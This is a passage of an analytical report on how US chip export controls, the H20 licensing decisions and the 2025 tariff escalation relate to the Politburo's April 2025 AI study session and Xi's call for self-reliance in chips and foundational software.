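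- On 13 January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries with capped imports, while China and other adversaries could buy nothing. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but BIS announced shortly before then that it would rescind the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.
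- On 25 March 2025, it blacklisted about 80 more organisations, over 50 of them Chinese. They included subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute.
- On 9 April 2025, it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now required a licence. Nvidia made this public on 15 April and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, mainly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The actual charge was $4.5 billion.

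China answered the December package within a day. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the US chip controls. The chip mattered because, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, its strong memory makes it ideal for running trained models, although it has too little computing power to train large ones well. Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in 2024, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips, according to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a German research institute on China.

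### Which controls came early enough?

The first three measures came early enough to affect the choice of topic. But the 2022 controls had been in force for two and a half years without prompting a session on AI, so they can't explain the timing of that choice. The December package and the Diffusion Framework fit the timing much better, since they came 144 and 102 days before the session.

No analyst appears to have claimed that either the chip controls or the tariffs put AI on the Politburo's agenda. Paul Triolo comes closest in the DigiChina forum, where he connects the session's timing to both DeepSeek and the leaders' growing concern about American technology controls. That is plausible, but the two influences are hard to separate because both were strongest in the same weeks.

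The March blacklistings came a month before the session and the H20 letter 16 days before, so they could hardly have affected the choice of topic, though they could have affected the speech.

DeepSeek may also have contributed to the H20 decision. Rhodium Group reports that some observers in Washington saw R1's success as a reason to extend the controls to chips like the H20, because China would need those chips to run such models at scale. If that argument persuaded the Trump administration, R1 influenced the circumstances of the session by affecting US policy as well as Chinese leaders.

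### The sentence on chips and software

Xi addresses the subject most directly when he asks for a concentrated effort on "high-end chips and foundational software" (高端芯片、基础软件). He also wants China's AI hardware and software to be independent, controllable and able to "operate in coordination" (协同运行).

The last phrase has received little attention, but it describes a real weakness. Huawei's 910B chip has roughly the same specifications as Nvidia's A100, according to MERICS, but it crashes often. Developers are also reluctant to switch because most AI models are written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's alternative, CANN, is immature, and a model that runs on one generation of its chips may need substantial changes to run on the next. China would therefore still depend on Nvidia even if it could make faster chips.

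China couldn't easily make advanced AI chips itself. As of 2025, only one Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, could produce 7-nanometre chips, and all Chinese chip designers were competing for its capacity. High-bandwidth memory had to come from abroad.

Triolo calls Xi's sentence "a direct response" to what the leaders probably see as an existential threat from falling behind in AI, and to American policies such as the Diffusion Framework. He expected the framework to isolate China and give Washington a veto over where anyone develops advanced AI. MERICS considers the emphasis on AI sovereignty a fairly recent shift and says American controls strengthened Beijing's belief that depending on foreign technology is a security risk.

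The December 2024 rules covered memory, chipmaking tools and chip design software, so Washington had restricted something in both categories Xi named, chips and "foundational software". The match is closer for chips, because "foundational software" is a broad Chinese term that also covers operating systems and databases. The main frameworks for building AI models, such as PyTorch, are open source, so MERICS thinks Washington is unlikely to be able to cut China off from them.

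However, the goal is older than these measures. China set up its national chip investment fund, the Big Fund, in 2014. At the 2018 study session, Xi called for core AI technologies to be firmly in China's own hands. The Five-Year Plan of March 2021 listed high-end chips and operating systems among the fields for concentrated research, 19 months before the first broad controls. This history is the strongest support for Helen Toner's view that the 2025 readout mostly repeats earlier messages.

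But China was already under American pressure when Xi used this language in 2018. In April of that year Washington had barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which nearly ruined it before Trump lifted the ban in July. The US blacklisted Huawei in 2019. Xi's insistence on self-reliance could therefore owe a good deal to export controls, even though it predates every measure listed above.

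Beijing wanted its own chip industry before Washington restricted sales, and has spent more on it since. The first phase of the Big Fund, China's state chip investment fund, was worth 139 billion yuan and the second 204 billion. The third, announced in 2024, was worth 340 billion, almost as much as the first two together. The increase suggests how much the US controls added to Chinese spending, though some of it would probably have happened anyway, because the industry was expanding and the most advanced factories are very expensive.

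So Triolo is probably right about the urgency, but "direct response" is too strong a description of Xi's sentence, which he could easily have spoken without the Diffusion Framework. The H20 decision also made an old demand more pressing, but every phrase in the readout can be explained without it.

MERICS also contrasts the new emphasis on sovereignty with earlier documents that called for international cooperation. The April readout has both.

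### Bill Bishop's two readings

Bill Bishop, who writes Sinocism, thought the readout's last paragraph, which made an offer to the Global South, read like "a smart response" to the Diffusion Framework. His interpretation makes sense because the United States was three weeks away from capping chip sales to most of the world.

The framework may have encouraged Xi's staff to give the theme a full paragraph, but Xi had made similar appeals before the framework existed. He said in 2024 that AI should not be a game for rich countries, according to a Reuters story on the session that Business Recorder reprinted. China had also sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted that July. Toner gives another reason for the paragraph's prominence, which is that the United States was retreating from international leadership and leaving China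 an opening.

Bishop also called the session "more bad news for Nvidia in China" and good news for Huawei. He expected the two countries to keep building separate AI systems no matter how far Washington relaxed its controls.

Washington soon relaxed its chip controls. Nvidia announced on 14 July 2025 that the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 chip in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump four days earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. This response suggests that Beijing had reasons for pursuing self-reliance beyond being unable to buy American chips.

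The pattern was similar with the H200, a much more powerful chip that Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

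Bishop's forecast has held up well, but it would be a mistake to credit the session with the outcome. Rhodium Group points out that a 2024 Chinese energy-efficiency rule already barred new H20 installations on paper. However, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese officials letting in a limited number of American chips, as one would expect from a government that wants independence but does not yet have enough chips of its own.

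### From 10% to 145%

The tariffs rose much faster than the chip controls, and most of the increase came in the eight days from 2 April.

| Date in 2025 | Total of new US tariffs on Chinese goods | China's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | 10% | 10% or 15% on some energy, machinery and vehicles |
| 4 March | 20% | 10% or 15% on many farm products |
| 2 April | 54% (announced) | 34% on all US goods; export controls on seven rare earths |
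| 8 April | 104% | 84% on all US goods |
| 9 April | 145% | 125% on all US goods |

The final US rate of 145% combines two 10% tariffs, which Trump justified by citing the fentanyl trade, with a "reciprocal" tariff of 125%. On 11 April, Washington exempted smartphones, computers and chips from the reciprocal tariff. The same day, China announced its 125% rate and said it would ignore further increases.

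China's rare-earth controls gave it more leverage than its tariffs did. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets in cars, electronics and weapons, and China dominates their processing. The controls required exporters to get licences, so Beijing could slow supplies without a formal ban.

The February tariff came 80 days before the session, just early enough to influence a hurried choice of topic, but a 10% tariff on all goods is not an obvious reason to study AI. The April increases came too late to affect anything but the wording. Shao (2025), in *U.S. tariffs will hasten, not slow, China’s drive for tech self-sufficiency*, argues that tariffs affect China's AI plans only indirectly, through the business decisions of the companies that AI start-ups serve. She expected the trade war to push China to invest more in technology even if it ended in a deal.

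### The economic meeting on the same day

The Politburo discussed the trade war at its regular monthly meeting on 25 April 2025, which was on the economy. Xinhua's official Chinese report gives this date, as does its English version, *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2025). Caixin's *Why April Politburo Meeting is Keeping Incremental Stimulus in Reserve* (2025) gives 23 April. *Stabilization and ‘Struggle’*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, gives 25 April in the text but 24 April in a photo caption.

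The Politburo's usual schedule is enough to explain the date of the AI session, without the tariffs. The Politburo typically discusses the economy in April, July and December, according to Fortune's *China vows to ready emergency plans, signals calm amid trade war* (2025). Trivium China's *Politburo signals economic policies to stay on course* (2025) notes that the April meeting took place on the Friday "as expected". The AI session followed that afternoon.

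The tariffs changed the language of the economic readout. The Politburo called for coordinating domestic economic work with the "international economic and trade struggle" (国际经贸斗争). China Banking News' *Communist Party polishes up its pre-set trade war game plan* reports that the Politburo had never used the phrase before. Hu (2025), an editor at the China Academy, explains that officials had previously spoken of "disputes" or "friction". "Struggle" is a heavier word in Party language, associated with mass campaigns and lasting conflict. The Politburo also warned of growing "external shocks" and asked for contingency plans.

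The Party's vocabulary changed more than its policies. In China Banking News's assessment, the Party mostly reaffirmed measures it had already prepared for a trade war, including more active fiscal policy and more support for consumption.

### One strategy or two meetings?

The Jamestown Foundation treats the two meetings as parts of one strategy. It says the Politburo adopted an approach of "stabilization" at home and "struggle" abroad, then extended it to a critical technology in the AI session. It cites Xi's demand for self-reliance and his talk of seizing the initiative (掌握主动权).

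At the economic meeting, the leaders called for continued work on core technologies and faster implementation of the AI Plus initiative, according to the official readout. Both themes return in the official text on the AI session, which suggests that the leaders saw AI partly as a source of growth. Such a source matters more when exports are at risk.

The AI readout does not mention tariffs, "struggle", "external shocks" or contingency plans for the economy. The same officials held both meetings on the same day, and Xinhua published the AI readout a day after the economic one, so Xi's staff could have repeated the economic readout's new language but left it out. Xi had already spoken in 2018 of gaining the initiative in AI, so that phrase is poor evidence of a response to the trade war. Officials had almost certainly chosen AI as the topic before the April tariffs, and the readout, which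 keeps to that topic, gives little sign that the tariffs changed what Xi said about it. The leaders may well still regard tariffs and technology as one contest with Washington, as the Jamestown Foundation argues.

News coverage made the link between the tariffs and Xi's call for AI self-reliance look firmer than it was. The Reuters story, as Business Recorder printed it, describes a technological rivalry and mentions American sanctions but not tariffs, so Reuters itself does not seem to have made the link. Geo News' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) credits Reuters but mentions the tariff war only in its headline. Gulf Today's *China calls for self-sufficiency in AI development* (2025) says in its text that the trade standoff could deprive China of key technologies. Its opening sentence is almost identical to that of the Reuters story, but the passage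 on tariffs is not in the Reuters story and probably came from elsewhere.

### The Geneva truce

The Jamestown Foundation also saw nothing in the April meetings to suggest that the Party was preparing to negotiate or de-escalate. On 12 May, 17 days after the session, China and the United States announced a 90-day truce in Geneva. Washington would cut its new tariffs from 145% to 30%, and Beijing would cut its own from 125% to 10%. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. On 24 April, the day before the Politburo met, he had told officials to expand trade with other countries.

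The Jamestown Foundation's remark described the readouts accurately but was a misleading guide to what Beijing would do, and there was evidence against it at the time. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Fortune on the day of the session, that the Foreign Ministry denied any talks while Beijing was quietly considering suspending its 125% tariff on some American goods. By 30 April, Japan's NLI Research Institute (2025) saw China preparing for a "protracted war" but thought the two sides were moving towards negotiation. A government that expects to bargain has good reason to sound unyielding beforehand, so the word "struggle" was compatible with either negotiation or a long conflict.

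The dispute continued after the truce. US courts struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and a proposed replacement of up to 20% on most Chinese goods had not taken effect by 3 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). China still charges an extra 10% on American goods and has suspended a further 24% until January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026).
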